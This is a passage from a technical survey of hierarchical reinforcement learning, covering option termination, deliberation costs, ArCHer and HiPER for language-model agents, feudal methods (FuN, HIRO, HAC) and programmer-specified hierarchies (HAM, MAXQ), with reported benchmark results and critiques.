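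Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, argue that a termination rule learned from the return can't be a reliable source of gains. They analyse the rule that the gradient drifts towards, under which an option continues only if its value exceeds V(s). If the high-level policy and the termination test use the same values, and V(s) is the highest of them, no option passes the test, so the rule stops the current option at every step.

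The rule can do harm if the high-level policy explores but the test does not. The high-level policy may favour an option because it has rarely tried it, but the test compares only current estimates and keeps the old option running. Liu and Jing constructed a worst case in which the regret, the reward lost compared with always making the best choice, grows in proportion to the number of steps T. Stopping at every step limits it to the order of log T. They also give an example in which blocking exploration helps.

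Liu and Jing cast doubt on whether temporal abstraction explains the original four-room result, in which Bacon and colleagues' method reaches the goal faster with more options. They repeated the training with 350 random seeds in a version where every step gives a reward of −1, and compared learned termination with forced stopping after every step. Going from one option to eight reduced the expected number of steps to the goal from 962.5 to 117.4 with learned termination, and from 963.2 to 122.5 with forced stopping. Almost all of the improvement therefore remained when no option lasted longer than one step.

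Liu and Jing trace it to a fault in how the low level learns. The original settings make each option's policy so sensitive that a single small advantage can fix its action in a state almost permanently. With the original sparse reward, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about three fifths of all states. Adding more options reduced the chance that all of them were wrong in the same state from 59 to 4 per cent, without making any single option better. When Liu and Jing added 10 per cent random actions to the low level halfway through training, the expected number of steps with a single option fell from 306.7 to 55.4, and all 350 runs improved. With eight options, the same change made results slightly worse. In their tests with neural networks and continuous positions, learned termination had no consistent effect.

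### Charging for each new choice

To keep options from shrinking, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage in the termination gradient. Harb and colleagues turned this adjustment into a general principle. They argue that choosing an option takes computation, whereas following one costs almost nothing, so a good set of options should let an agent with limited resources decide less often. They charge the agent a deliberation cost η (eta) whenever an option stops, and maximize

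expected return − η × expected discounted number of stops

Longer options spread the cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ after each step, its average cost per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, an option that always stops after one step costs η per step, and one that continues with probability 0.9 costs about a ninth of that. The termination gradient uses A + η instead of A, so an option becomes more likely to stop only if choosing again is better by more than η.

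The cost acts as a local reward, so it changes what the agent optimizes. When η is above zero, the best policy under the new objective may keep following an option even when another would earn more task reward. If the cost enters every value estimate, all levels still share one objective, but it is no longer the task reward. Harb and colleagues also tried a version in which the cost affects only the termination functions and everything else still learns from the task reward.

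With this second version and η = 0.02, scores rose in all four Atari games that they tested:

| Game | No cost | η = 0.02, termination only |
|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 880 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 5,400 |
| Breakout | 395 | 430 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 20,100 |

In Amidar, where the player moves along a grid of paths, the options now lasted for long stretches and stopped mainly at intersections. But the right cost was hard to find. At η = 0.03 all four scores fell again, and when the cost was included in every value estimate, the Asterix score was 700 at one setting and 8,700 at another. The effect also depends on the size of a game's rewards, so a cost that works in one game may hardly matter in another. Harb and colleagues built their agent on a flat method whose published scores were higher than those in the right-hand column in every game except Amidar, though the two sets of scores came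 from different starting positions.

The agent cannot learn the cost by maximizing the return. Ammoura and colleagues show that if the policies stay fixed, a positive cost only subtracts from the objective, so maximizing the objective drives the cost to zero. The incentive for lasting choices must therefore come from something other than the return.

They instead set the penalty for stopping to the difference in value between the running option and its best alternative, or to zero if the alternative is at least as good. The penalty is then large only where the running option is clearly the best. They compared this with fixed penalties and with an earlier method whose penalty depends on how long an option has lasted. The table gives averages over ten training runs in the four rooms.

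| Cost of stopping | Steps to the goal | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at 0.005 | 33.0 | 1.7 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Based on duration | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Based on the difference in value | 19.1 | 3.0 |

The duration-based cost produced by far the longest options and the longest routes, so an option's length is a poor measure of its usefulness. In Pinball, Ammoura and colleagues moved the target after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, the agent with the value-based cost reached the target 52 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a fixed cost and 15 per cent for the duration-based one, although results varied widely between runs. The value-based cost depends on the critic ranking the options correctly. It also affects the values from which the agent computes it, and whether the combined updates converge is an open question.

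### ArCHer: a boundary at the end of each utterance

Language models offer a way to avoid learned termination. A model that talks to a user or operates a website produces one token at a time, but the environment responds only to a complete utterance. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the utterance as the unit of the high level and the token as the unit of the low level. The high level can't switch more than once per utterance, which keeps the two levels from merging.

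The high level in ArCHer is a critic that learns the value of whole utterances from the task reward. It uses Q-learning-style updates and can reuse stored conversations from earlier versions of the model. The low level is the language model, which learns by policy gradient. Its reward, given at the end of each utterance, is the critic's estimate of that utterance's advantage. The agent generates this reward internally, but the reward is an estimate of the task reward still to come, not a separate subgoal. The two levels therefore have the same aim to the extent that the critic is accurate.

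An utterance-level critic also has fewer steps over which errors can build up than a token-level critic. Zhou and colleagues derived upper bounds on the worst-case error in each critic's advantage estimates. The token-level bound is γ√L times the utterance-level bound, where L is the maximum number of tokens in an utterance. With L = 64 and γ = 0.95, it is 7.6 times as large.

Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model even then, on several tasks, including a game of Twenty Questions in which each question before the right answer gives a reward of −1. ArCHer reached an average return of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy, needed more than 100,000. The comparison does not isolate the effect of hierarchy, because PPO also discards its data after each update while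 ArCHer reuses it. Another method, which used an utterance-level critic only to rank candidate utterances from a frozen model, improved faster than ArCHer at first but often ended with lower scores.

GPT-2 trained with ArCHer outperformed the much larger GPT-3.5 with expert-written prompts on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent has to buy an item that matches a description. But ArCHer's hierarchy covers only the tokens within each turn, so it has no choices that last for several turns.

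### HiPER: switching between subgoals in words

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added choices that can last for several turns. On every turn, a single language model writes a decision to keep or switch its subgoal, then the subgoal, then an action. It copies the old subgoal if it decides to keep it, and otherwise writes a new one, such as "find and cool a cup". The subgoal serves as an option, but the model can write any subgoal instead of choosing from a fixed set. No one tells the model which subgoals are good, and it receives no reward for reaching one.

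A critic estimates two values. V_high(s) is the expected return when the model chooses a new subgoal in state s, and V_low(s, z) is the expected return in state s when the current subgoal is z. Peng and colleagues use these values to compute a separate advantage for each of the three decisions, and they use each advantage to update the tokens that express that decision.

For the decision to switch, the estimated advantage is

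A_switch = (q − p) (V_high(s) − V_low(s, z))

Here z is the previous subgoal, p is the probability that the model switches, and q is 1 if it switched and 0 if it kept the subgoal. If a new subgoal is worth 6, the old one is worth 5 and p is 0.2, switching has an advantage of 0.8 and keeping has one of −0.2. Training on either outcome raises p. The difference in values is the same quantity as V − Q in the option-critic.

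The other two advantages build on generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a common method for flat learners. GAE computes a residual for each step, which is how much better the step turned out than the critic predicted. An action's advantage is the sum of the residuals from that step on, with each later residual multiplied by another factor of γλ. With λ = 1, the estimate uses the actual rewards to the end, and with smaller λ it relies more on the critic.

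For the choice of subgoal, all the turns on which the subgoal stays in force count as one SMDP step. If this segment lasts k turns, earns a discounted reward R and ends in state s′, its residual is

δ_high = R + γᵏ V_high(s′) − V_high(s)

The advantage adds up the residuals of this segment and the ones after it. For an action, the residual is

δ_low = r + γ V_low(s′, z) − V_low(s, z)

and the sum stops at the end of the segment. On the segment's last turn, V_high(s′) takes the place of V_low(s′, z). This term is the exit value, so the low level gets credit for ending a subgoal in a state from which the rest of the task will go well. Peng and colleagues call the whole scheme hierarchical advantage estimation.

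They prove that the resulting policy gradient is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if λ = 1 at both levels and the critic's values are exact. Otherwise the gradient has the usual errors of GAE and of a learned critic. Their experiments used λ = 0.95 and a learned critic, so the proof doesn't cover them.

A second theorem shows that, under the same conditions, the action advantages vary no more than those of flat GAE applied to the same runs. The variance falls because the estimate replaces the random rewards after the segment with their expected value and compares each action with the average for the current subgoal instead of the average for the state. Flat GAE doesn't replace those rewards when λ = 1, but with a smaller λ it also relies on predicted values, so the benefit over flat methods is probably smaller in practice than the theorem suggests. The theorem covers only the action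 advantages, not the other two.

### HiPER's results and ablations

Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet. They trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The best earlier method was GiGPO, a flat learner that also compares actions taken from the same state in different runs. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

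| Method | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 82.8 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 51.5 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 75.2 | 86.7 | 67.4 |
| HiPER | 97.4 | 83.3 | 95.3 | 71.4 |

Among the ALFWorld tasks, HiPER's 7B model had its largest lead over GiGPO on those that require finding and placing two objects, where it scored 95.5 per cent against GiGPO's 79.2 per cent. It also learned faster than PPO, passing 80 per cent on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while PPO needed about 140.

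Some of this gain comes from the output format. Peng and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model with flat methods while having it write switch decisions and subgoals as HiPER does. With PPO, this format raised ALFWorld success from 68.2 to 81.3 per cent. With GiGPO, it raised success from 86.7 to 91.1 per cent, which is still 4.2 points below HiPER. The format did not help GRPO, a third flat method.

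Peng and colleagues conclude that the model can learn useful high-level planning from outcome rewards alone, but their training reward included more than the outcome. The model received 10 for success and lost 0.1 for a badly formatted answer, and HiPER also received a small penalty on every turn it kept its subgoal. They added this last penalty to encourage the model to explore new subgoals rather than follow one for the whole episode. It is the opposite of the deliberation cost, which penalizes the agent for choosing again.

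Without the penalty, the 1.5B model succeeded on 76.6 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, slightly less than PPO with the same output format. A penalty of 0.1 per turn raised this to 90.9 per cent, and 0.3 raised it to 95.3 per cent. At 0.3, the penalty for keeping a subgoal for ten turns is 3, which is substantial next to the reward of 10 for success. The ablations do not include PPO with the same penalty, so they cannot show how much of HiPER's lead comes from its advantage estimates.

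HiPER can also switch too often. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained it with two smaller models. With the smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, it ended up replacing a subgoal that was only one turn old on more than half of all turns. It also kept other subgoals for too long, so both of the option-critic's failures appeared in the same agent. The penalty for keeping a subgoal may have contributed to the frequent switching, but even without that penalty, the advantage for switching takes no account of how long a subgoal has lasted.

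Their remedy, STAC, penalizes both replacing a subgoal after one turn and keeping it for more than about eight. As in the second version of the deliberation cost, the penalties affect only how the model learns to switch and leave the rewards and the critic's targets unchanged. With Qwen3-0.6B, the average subgoal lasted 4.0 turns on ALFWorld and 2.9 on WebShop.

| Model and task | HiPER | With the added costs |
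|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ALFWorld | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, WebShop | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ALFWorld | 28.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WebShop | 1.8% | 17.6% |

These are success rates at each run's best checkpoint, averaged over only three runs. The gains suggest that training on HiPER's shared return had not taught the agent to switch as well as it could, but Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues chose the two time limits themselves rather than having the agent learn them from the task reward.

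## Feudal hierarchies: rewarding the lower level for obedience

In a feudal hierarchy, each level has its own reward. The high-level policy gives a command, and the low-level policy gets its reward for carrying it out, whether or not this helps with the task. The option-critic and HiPER instead train every level on the task reward, and both need extra penalties to control how often the agent switches. Dayan and Hinton presented the feudal approach in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* in 1992, and several neural-network methods of the 2010s used it again.

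### Reward hiding and information hiding

A feudal hierarchy can have any number of levels. Each manager sets tasks for the sub-managers directly below it and receives its own tasks from the super-manager above it. Only the lowest level acts on the environment. Dayan and Hinton based the design on two principles, reward hiding and information hiding.

Reward hiding means that a manager rewards a sub-manager only for carrying out the manager's commands. The sub-manager receives the reward for reaching its subgoal even if the manager set the wrong subgoal, and receives no reward for missing it even if its actions happen to achieve the manager's own goal.

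The main benefit is that low-level policies can become competent before the agent has ever solved the whole task, because their rewards do not depend on the task reward. On the keypad lock, for example, sub-policies with their own rewards can learn their runs of keys long before the agent first opens the lock. If a command is a mistake, the sub-manager has still learned how to carry it out, and only the manager has to change.

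Information hiding means each level observes the environment only in as much detail as its own choices require. A sub-manager does not observe the task that its manager received, and a super-manager does not observe how its manager divided up the work. A manager still needs to detect whether its subordinate completed the task and how much this cost.

The commands have no meaning at first. Each command is part of the state in a sub-manager's Q-learning, and it gains meaning as the sub-manager learns which actions earn a reward while that command is in force.

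### The maze experiment

Dayan and Hinton demonstrated the system in a grid maze with a barrier and a goal in an unknown place. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into four smaller squares, and so on down to single cells, with a manager for each square. Most managers could give five commands: go north, south, east or west, or search for the goal inside the current square. The top level could only order a search, because its square was the whole maze, and the bottom level could only move, because a single cell contained nothing to search.

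Suppose the agent is in the north-western quarter and the command for that quarter is to go east. The quarter's manager observes only which of its four squares the agent is in. It orders moves between these squares until the agent crosses the eastern edge, and the levels below break each move into smaller ones. A command stays in force until the agent enters a different square at that level. A manager has at most 100 Q-values to learn, however large the maze is, because there are four positions, five possible commands from above and five commands it can give.

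Each level learns the lengths of paths by Q-learning, but updates its values only if all the levels below it obeyed their orders. Dayan and Hinton write that managers should learn only from "the fruits of the honest labour of sub-managers". If a manager orders a move east and the agent moves north instead, the result provides no information about the value of going east.

The rule addresses a difficulty specific to hierarchies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these systems have to assign credit across levels as well as across time. When a task goes badly, the manager may have set a poor goal, or the worker may have missed a good one. In Dayan and Hinton's system, a manager discards the experience when its subordinate fails to carry out a command, so it is not penalised for the subordinate's mistake. This slows the upper levels' learning at the start, because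 subordinates fail often and leave them little experience to learn from. The system therefore learned from the bottom up at first. Later the top levels learned quickly, because they have few states, and their commands then guided learning further down.

In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system learned to reach the goal more slowly than one-step Q-learning at first, then much faster. Dayan and Hinton attribute the slow start to wasted actions, since the system had to learn not to order impossible moves or searches in the wrong places. They attribute the later advantage to exploration, since the top level could send the agent straight to a part of the maze once it had settled on one. When they moved the goal, the feudal system was again slower at first and faster later. It already had the low-level skills for getting around, but took time to stop searching in the old place. Across mazes of different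 sizes, it overtook Q-learning sooner when the task was more complex.

Dayan and Hinton caution that they made little effort to tune the learning parameters, so the curves should be interpreted carefully. One-step Q-learning is also a weak baseline, because it assigns credit slowly. The experiment shows that a feudal hierarchy can learn all its levels together and gain from it, but does not show how large the gain would be over a better flat learner.

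### Weaknesses of the 1992 design

Dayan and Hinton list several weaknesses of their system. It needs a sensible division of the state space, which they supplied by hand for the maze. Even there, the division led to some poor routes. In one cell beside the barrier, for example, the trained agent went north when south was better.

Reward hiding can also waste effort, because a sub-manager has to learn every task that its manager might set, including those that never help. For example, the trained system could cross efficiently between quarters of the maze that were not on the way to the goal. Such skills are useful if the goal moves, and Dayan and Hinton expected the method to work best in environments where the tasks change.

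Information hiding keeps the tables small, and without it each level would face a problem as large as the original one. But a sub-manager that doesn't know its super-manager's task will sometimes miss a shortcut. Dayan and Hinton were more concerned that information hiding can violate the Markov property, because the result of a high-level command may depend on details that the high level can't observe, such as which side of a barrier the agent is on. In the worst case, this makes the problem insoluble.

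### Jameson's two designs

Dayan and Hinton compare their system with independent work by John Jameson, who tried both a separate reward for the low level and a shared one. *Reinforcement Control with Hierarchical Backpropagated Adaptive Critics*, Jameson's manuscript (dated 1990, but cited by Dayan and Hinton as 1992), uses a cart that has to balance a pole without hitting either end of its track. The pole needs correcting many times a second, while the cart drifts slowly in the direction the pole leans. Jameson therefore had a low-level controller push the cart 50 times a second, and a high-level controller send the low-level one a new number, called the plan, every 40 pushes.

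In one design, the plan was a target angle for the pole. The high level learned from the task reward, and the low level learned from the squared difference between the target and actual angles. This is effectively reward hiding. Nine of 10 runs succeeded, compared with six of 30 for a single-level controller at the same speed.

In the other design, both levels received the task's reward signal. Given enough time, the low level learned to ignore the plans, because its reward didn't depend on them and it treated them as disturbances to cancel out. Jameson then added a term to the low level's training that made its predicted future reward depend on the plan, without specifying how it should respond. The low level now responded reliably, but often in ways that didn't help the high level, and only five of 15 runs succeeded.

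Dayan and Hinton report that both designs learned to balance the pole "very effectively", but this overstates the results for the shared reward. The comparison is small, however, and Jameson trained the levels one after the other. The separate reward also built in Jameson's knowledge that the pole's angle was the right quantity to command. The failure of the shared reward resembles the collapse of options in the option-critic. If the low level can earn the task reward without guidance, that reward gives it no incentive to follow guidance.

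### FeUdal Networks: goals as directions

In Dayan and Hinton's maze, the commands came from a hand-made grid. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) replaced the grid with a space that the agent learns. The agent, FuN, has one manager and one worker, both recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step. The manager turns the current image into a state s, which is a list of numbers, and outputs a goal g, which is the direction in which s should change over the next c steps (10 in the experiments).

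Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many places. In Seaquest, for example, one learned goal made the submarine swim up for air.

The manager learns only from the task reward. Its parameters θ change in the direction

∇g = A ∇_θ cos(s′ − s, g)

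where s′ is the state c steps after s. The cosine is 1 if the state changed exactly in the direction of the goal, 0 if it changed at right angles to it, and −1 if it changed in the opposite direction. A is the manager's advantage, meaning the task return minus the return it had predicted. If things went better than predicted, the update turns the goal towards the direction in which the state actually moved. If they went worse, it turns the goal away from that direction.

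The manager therefore learns even when the worker disobeys, unlike the managers of 1992. Vezhnevets and colleagues show that the update is a correct policy gradient if the state's direction of change follows a certain bell-shaped distribution around the goal. An untrained worker does not behave like this, but its reward pushes it to do so. At each step t the worker receives the local reward

r_I = (1/c) Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i})

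where the sum runs over i = 1 to c. The formula compares the change since each of the last c steps with the goal from that step and takes the average.

FuN relaxes reward hiding by having the worker maximize R + αR_I, where R is the task return, R_I is the return from the local reward, and α is a weight that Vezhnevets and colleagues drew at random between 0 and 1 for each run. At α = 0 both levels would learn from the task reward alone, as in Jameson's second design. As a safeguard against the worker ignoring the manager's goals, FuN passes the goals through a layer with no constant term and multiplies them into the worker's policy, so the worker can't replace them with a fixed input.

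Vezhnevets and colleagues compared FuN with a flat recurrent network of about the same size on Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, the player must fetch a key and open a door to leave the first room. FuN solved this room in under 200 million training steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. The flat network needed over 300 million steps to solve it, then stayed at 400 points until about 900 million. FuN also scored higher in Ms. Pac-Man, Amidar, Gravitar and Enduro, and its best score in Frostbite was about seven times that of the other agents. The flat network scored higher in Seaquest, Breakout and Alien, and the two scored about the same in Hero and Space Invaders. The curves average only the best five of 100 runs with random settings, so they don't show how well each method usually did.

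"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" also tests memory in simulated 3D mazes. In one, the agent has to find a hidden platform in a round pool and then find it again from new starting points. After its first success, FuN searched along a circle at the platform's distance from the centre, while the flat network kept circling at roughly the same radius wherever the platform was. FuN learned faster and earned more reward than the flat network in these memory tasks. FuN's manager had a memory whose parts update slowly, in turn. That memory alone did not explain the gain, because a flat agent with it generally did worse than both FuN and the original flat network.

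Vezhnevets and colleagues tested the choice of reward more directly with ablations. When they removed the local reward and trained the manager through the worker's gradients, as in the option-critic, performance fell sharply. A purely feudal version, in which the worker learned only from the local reward, did better than this but worse than the full FuN. In Gravitar and Amidar, scores tended to rise with α, the weight on the local reward, while in other games the best α was often below 1. Shortening the manager's horizon from ten steps to one hurt performance less than most of the other changes, so much of FuN's advantage did not depend on long-range goals.

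### HIRO: correcting old experience

FuN discards experience after learning from it, so it needs a great deal of new experience. Methods that replay stored experience need far less, but a manager's stored records become outdated as its worker improves. Early in training, for example, the manager might tell a robot to walk five metres forward, and the untrained worker might go two metres to the left instead. The stored record pairs "five metres forward" with a position to the left and whatever reward the robot found there. Once the worker has learned to walk, the same command has a different effect, but the manager keeps learning from the old record. This non-stationarity arises whenever levels learn together, and replay makes it worse by preserving the results of earlier versions of the worker. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) summarizes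 a proof that Q-learning can nevertheless converge at every level.

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the problem by rewriting the commands in old records. Their method, HIRO, also drops FuN's learned space. A goal g is a desired change in the robot's observed position and joint angles, so the target is s + g. At each step the worker receives the reward

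r = −‖s + g − s′‖

which is minus the distance between its new state s′ and the target. The goal for the next step becomes s + g − s′, which keeps the target in the same place. If the robot is at position 3 and the goal is +5, the target is 8. A step to position 4 earns −4, and the goal becomes +4. After c steps the manager sets a new goal. The manager learns from the sum of the task rewards over those steps, and the worker never receives any of them.

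Before the manager learns from an old record, HIRO replaces its goal with one that would make the current worker repeat the recorded actions as closely as possible. Let a_i be the recorded actions, s_i the recorded states and μ the current worker's policy. The new goal g̃ should minimize

Σ ‖a_i − μ(s_i, g̃_i)‖²

where the sum runs over the steps of the record, and g̃_i is the goal after i steps with its target held in place. HIRO tries ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random goals near that change. In the example, it would probably replace "five metres forward" with something close to "two metres left". The record then pairs a command with a result that the current worker would plausibly produce. Nachum and colleagues also tried keeping the goal and weighting each record by how likely the current worker was to repeat its actions. This is correct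 on average, but the weights varied too much to be useful.

The HIRO experiments used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. In Ant Gather, it collects apples and avoids bombs. In Ant Maze, it walks around a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, it must go around a block and push it aside, because walking straight ahead would jam the block in its path. In Ant Fall, it must push a block into a chasm and cross over it. The table shows the average score in Ant Gather and the success rates in the other tasks for the best policies found within ten million steps, over ten runs.

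| Method | Gather | Maze | Push | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| HIRO with FuN's cosine reward | 0.85 | 16% | 6% | 7% |
| HIRO with a learned goal space | 0.03 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HIRO with both, and FuN's manager update | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nachum and colleagues argue that goals in the raw observation space give the worker a useful reward from the first step, whereas goals in a learned space mean little until training is under way. However, the ant's coordinates are an unusually convenient goal space, and an Atari screen offers nothing comparable, so the results do not contradict FuN's. The comparison also used an imitation of FuN built into HIRO, because the original code was not available.

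A flat learner made almost no progress on these tasks. An adapted option-critic did not work either, which Nachum and colleagues attribute mainly to its low level having to learn to walk from the task reward alone. Relabelling mattered less than expected in the easier tasks, where HIRO did quite well without it, but it clearly helped in Ant Push and Ant Fall. In Ant Gather, the best results came from training the worker first and then freezing it, which removes the need for correction. Freezing hurt performance on the harder tasks because the worker could no longer adapt to new parts of the environment.

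The three navigation tasks rewarded the manager at every step for being near the target. They were hard because the direct route was blocked, not because rewards were rare. Hiding the task reward completely from the worker, as HIRO does, also has a drawback that the scores do not measure separately. In Ant Gather, walking into a bomb lowers only the manager's reward, so the worker is not penalized for hitting one on the way to its goal.

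Later teams have not matched the original scores on the two hardest tasks. In *S3*, Srivastava and Jerath (2026) trained HIRO for five million steps and measured success rates of 79 per cent in Ant Maze, 13 per cent in Ant Push and 6 per cent in Ant Fall. In *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) trained their own version of HIRO for the full ten million steps and measured 0 per cent in Ant Push and 9.6 per cent in Ant Fall. Some of the gap may come from differences in code and from the fact that the original scores were for the best policy found during training. Even so, HIRO's success on these tasks looks much less dependable than it did from the 2018 figures.

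### Hierarchical Actor-Critic: pretending that the worker succeeded

Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) introduced a simpler form of relabelling at about the same time in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*. Their method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), trains each level as if the levels below it were already perfect. Every level receives a goal state from above and has at most H steps to reach it. In each step, the bottom level takes a primitive action, and every other level sets a subgoal for the level below. With three levels and H = 10, the agent can take up to 1,000 primitive actions, but no level has to learn a sequence of more than ten decisions.

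If the manager sets state A as the goal and the worker ends up in state B, HAC stores the record as if the goal had been B. A perfect worker given that goal would also have reached B, so the record stays valid however the real worker changes, and the manager can start learning before the worker is competent. HIRO's relabelled records describe the current worker, and Levy and colleagues argue that its manager may have to wait for the worker's behaviour to stabilise.

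The substitution works only if the manager's reward doesn't depend on how the worker got to B, since nobody knows which path a perfect worker would have taken. HAC therefore gives every level a reward of −1 for each attempt that does not reach its goal and 0 for one that does. Liu and Jing point out that two workers may reach the same place after collecting rewards of 1 and 10 on the way, and relabeling the subgoal does not make those returns equal. HAC's correction therefore suits tasks where the aim is to reach a goal in as few attempts as possible, but not tasks with penalties or rewards along the route.

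Because such rewards are sparse, HAC also rewrites goals. After a series of attempts, it copies the records and replaces the original goal in the copies with a state the agent reached, so at least one copy contains a success. This extends hindsight experience replay, an earlier technique for flat learners, to every level.

A manager that learns only from imagined successes is never penalized for setting impossible subgoals. HAC therefore tests subgoals 30 per cent of the time. In a test, the levels below must pursue the subgoal without random exploration, and the manager receives a penalty of −H if they miss it. When Levy and colleagues left out these tests, the manager always learned to set subgoals that were too far away. It set subgoals that were too close when they penalized every miss, including those caused by the worker's random exploration.

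Levy and colleagues tested HAC in grid worlds and with simulated robots. Three-level agents did better than two-level agents in every task, and two-level agents did better than flat learners that also used hindsight replay. The two-level version clearly outperformed HIRO in three robot tasks, but HIRO did not use hindsight replay for its goals, so this does not show that HAC's way of relabelling commands is better. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two kinds of relabelling in Ant Maze. Both led to faster learning than no relabelling, and HIRO's kind did better than HAC's.

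### What recent methods keep

Hierarchies now commonly use policies that take a goal as input, and Klissarov and colleagues note that the goal may come from a language model. Recent methods mostly keep the feudal division of labour between manager and worker, but change how the manager learns or how the worker gets its skills.

Srivastava and Jerath keep HIRO's relative goals and distance reward but also give the manager a local reward. A separate network predicts where the worker will end up for each goal, and the manager loses reward if the predictions are widely spread. The manager might then send the robot to a hallway junction that the worker reaches reliably instead of through a narrow doorway where the robot sometimes gets stuck. In Ant Fall, this raised the success rate from HIRO's 6 per cent to 37 per cent. In Ant Push, the gain from 13 to 19 per cent was small compared with the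 variation between the five runs.

Liu and Jing identify a gap in HIRO's relabelling. If a record's goal is changed from A to B, the manager learns something about B but nothing directly about A, the goal it chose. Their method also learns from individual primitive actions, which is possible because the environment's response to an action does not depend on the goal behind it. For a chosen goal, it estimates the task return with one step left before the manager sets the next goal, with two steps left, and so on, assuming the current worker carries out those steps. It combines these estimates with relabelled records. In Ant Fall, the method succeeded 32.8 per cent of the time, against 9.6 per cent for their version of HIRO. In Ant Push, it succeeded 14 per cent of the time, against 0 for HIRO, but with only five pairs of runs this difference could be due to chance.

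Other papers adjust the subgoals to suit the low level. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) starts with robot policies that imitate human demonstrations, in which the high level may set subgoals that the low level can't reach. It then retrains the high level, using as subgoals the states that the low level reached. HAC does this too, but this method keeps only states from successful attempts at the task. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) examines how to describe a subgoal to the low level. A description that captured how far away a goal was, which is enough to judge the goal's value, led to much lower success than one that preserved what the low level needed to choose its actions.

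Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, keep the separation between choosing goals and pursuing them but remove the worker's reward. Their agent has to decide whether to work alone or join a partner who may want different things. They reason that the best way to pick an apple is the same for everyone, while the decision to pick one depends on who wants apples. The low level therefore learns by imitating recorded behaviour, which an encoder sorts by goal without labels. Only the high level uses reinforcement learning, with the task reward. In two grid-world tasks, the agent earned more reward than a flat learner and two methods designed for working with unfamiliar partners.

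## HAM and MAXQ: subtasks laid down by a programmer

Dayan and Hinton divided their maze by hand, using a scheme that suits little besides mazes. Hierarchies of abstract machines (HAM) and MAXQ, both from the late 1990s, let a programmer specify the structure of almost any task and have the agent learn the remaining choices. In a HAM, the agent learns the choices at every level from the task reward. In MAXQ, it learns each subtask only from the rewards it receives until that subtask ends, and the programmer can add a local reward at the end.

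People often know how a task divides into parts without knowing the best action in every state. For example, they know that a taxi must fetch its passenger before delivering them, but not which turns it should take. Automated planning already uses such knowledge. Parr and Russell point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* that planners with a library of ways to break large activities into smaller ones can produce plans of tens of thousands of steps, while flat planners manage only tens.

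Neither method learns the hierarchy. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, defends this by comparing it with the history of belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. At first, engineers drew these networks by hand and experts supplied the probabilities. Later methods learned the probabilities from data, and eventually the structure too.

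### Hierarchies of abstract machines

A HAM is a partial program for the agent. It consists of machines that can call one another, and each machine has states of four types:

- an action state takes a primitive action in the environment;
- a call state runs another machine as a subroutine;
- a choice state offers several next machine states and leaves the decision to learning;
- a stop state ends the machine and returns control to its caller.

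After an action or a call, the next machine state depends on the current one and on what the agent observes. The programmer decides how much choice to leave the agent. A machine that only ever offers "right" or "down" rules out every policy that goes up or left. A machine without choice states fully specifies the agent's behavior, and one that offers every action at every step imposes no constraint.

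Parr and Russell tested the idea in a maze of about 3,600 states, made of hallways with obstacles. Each move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise goes sideways, and the only reward is 5 for reaching the goal. Their program has three levels. At each intersection, the top level chooses one of four directions. The middle level has a machine for each direction, which moves the agent along the hallway to the next intersection. When the agent meets an obstacle, the machine chooses among four strategies, two that follow the wall and two that back away before trying again. The bottom level carries out the chosen strategy in primitive actions.

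Following the wall fails if the obstacle is hollow on the side facing the agent. Backing away gets past any obstacle in this maze but can waste time. The programmer knows these general facts but not which strategy suits which obstacle, so the program leaves that choice open.

### How program and environment form an SMDP

Parr and Russell find the best choices for the program by combining it with the environment into a single decision process. Each state of this process pairs a machine state with an environment state. In an action state, both parts change and the agent receives the task reward. In a choice state, the agent's decision changes only the machine part, earns no reward and takes no time.

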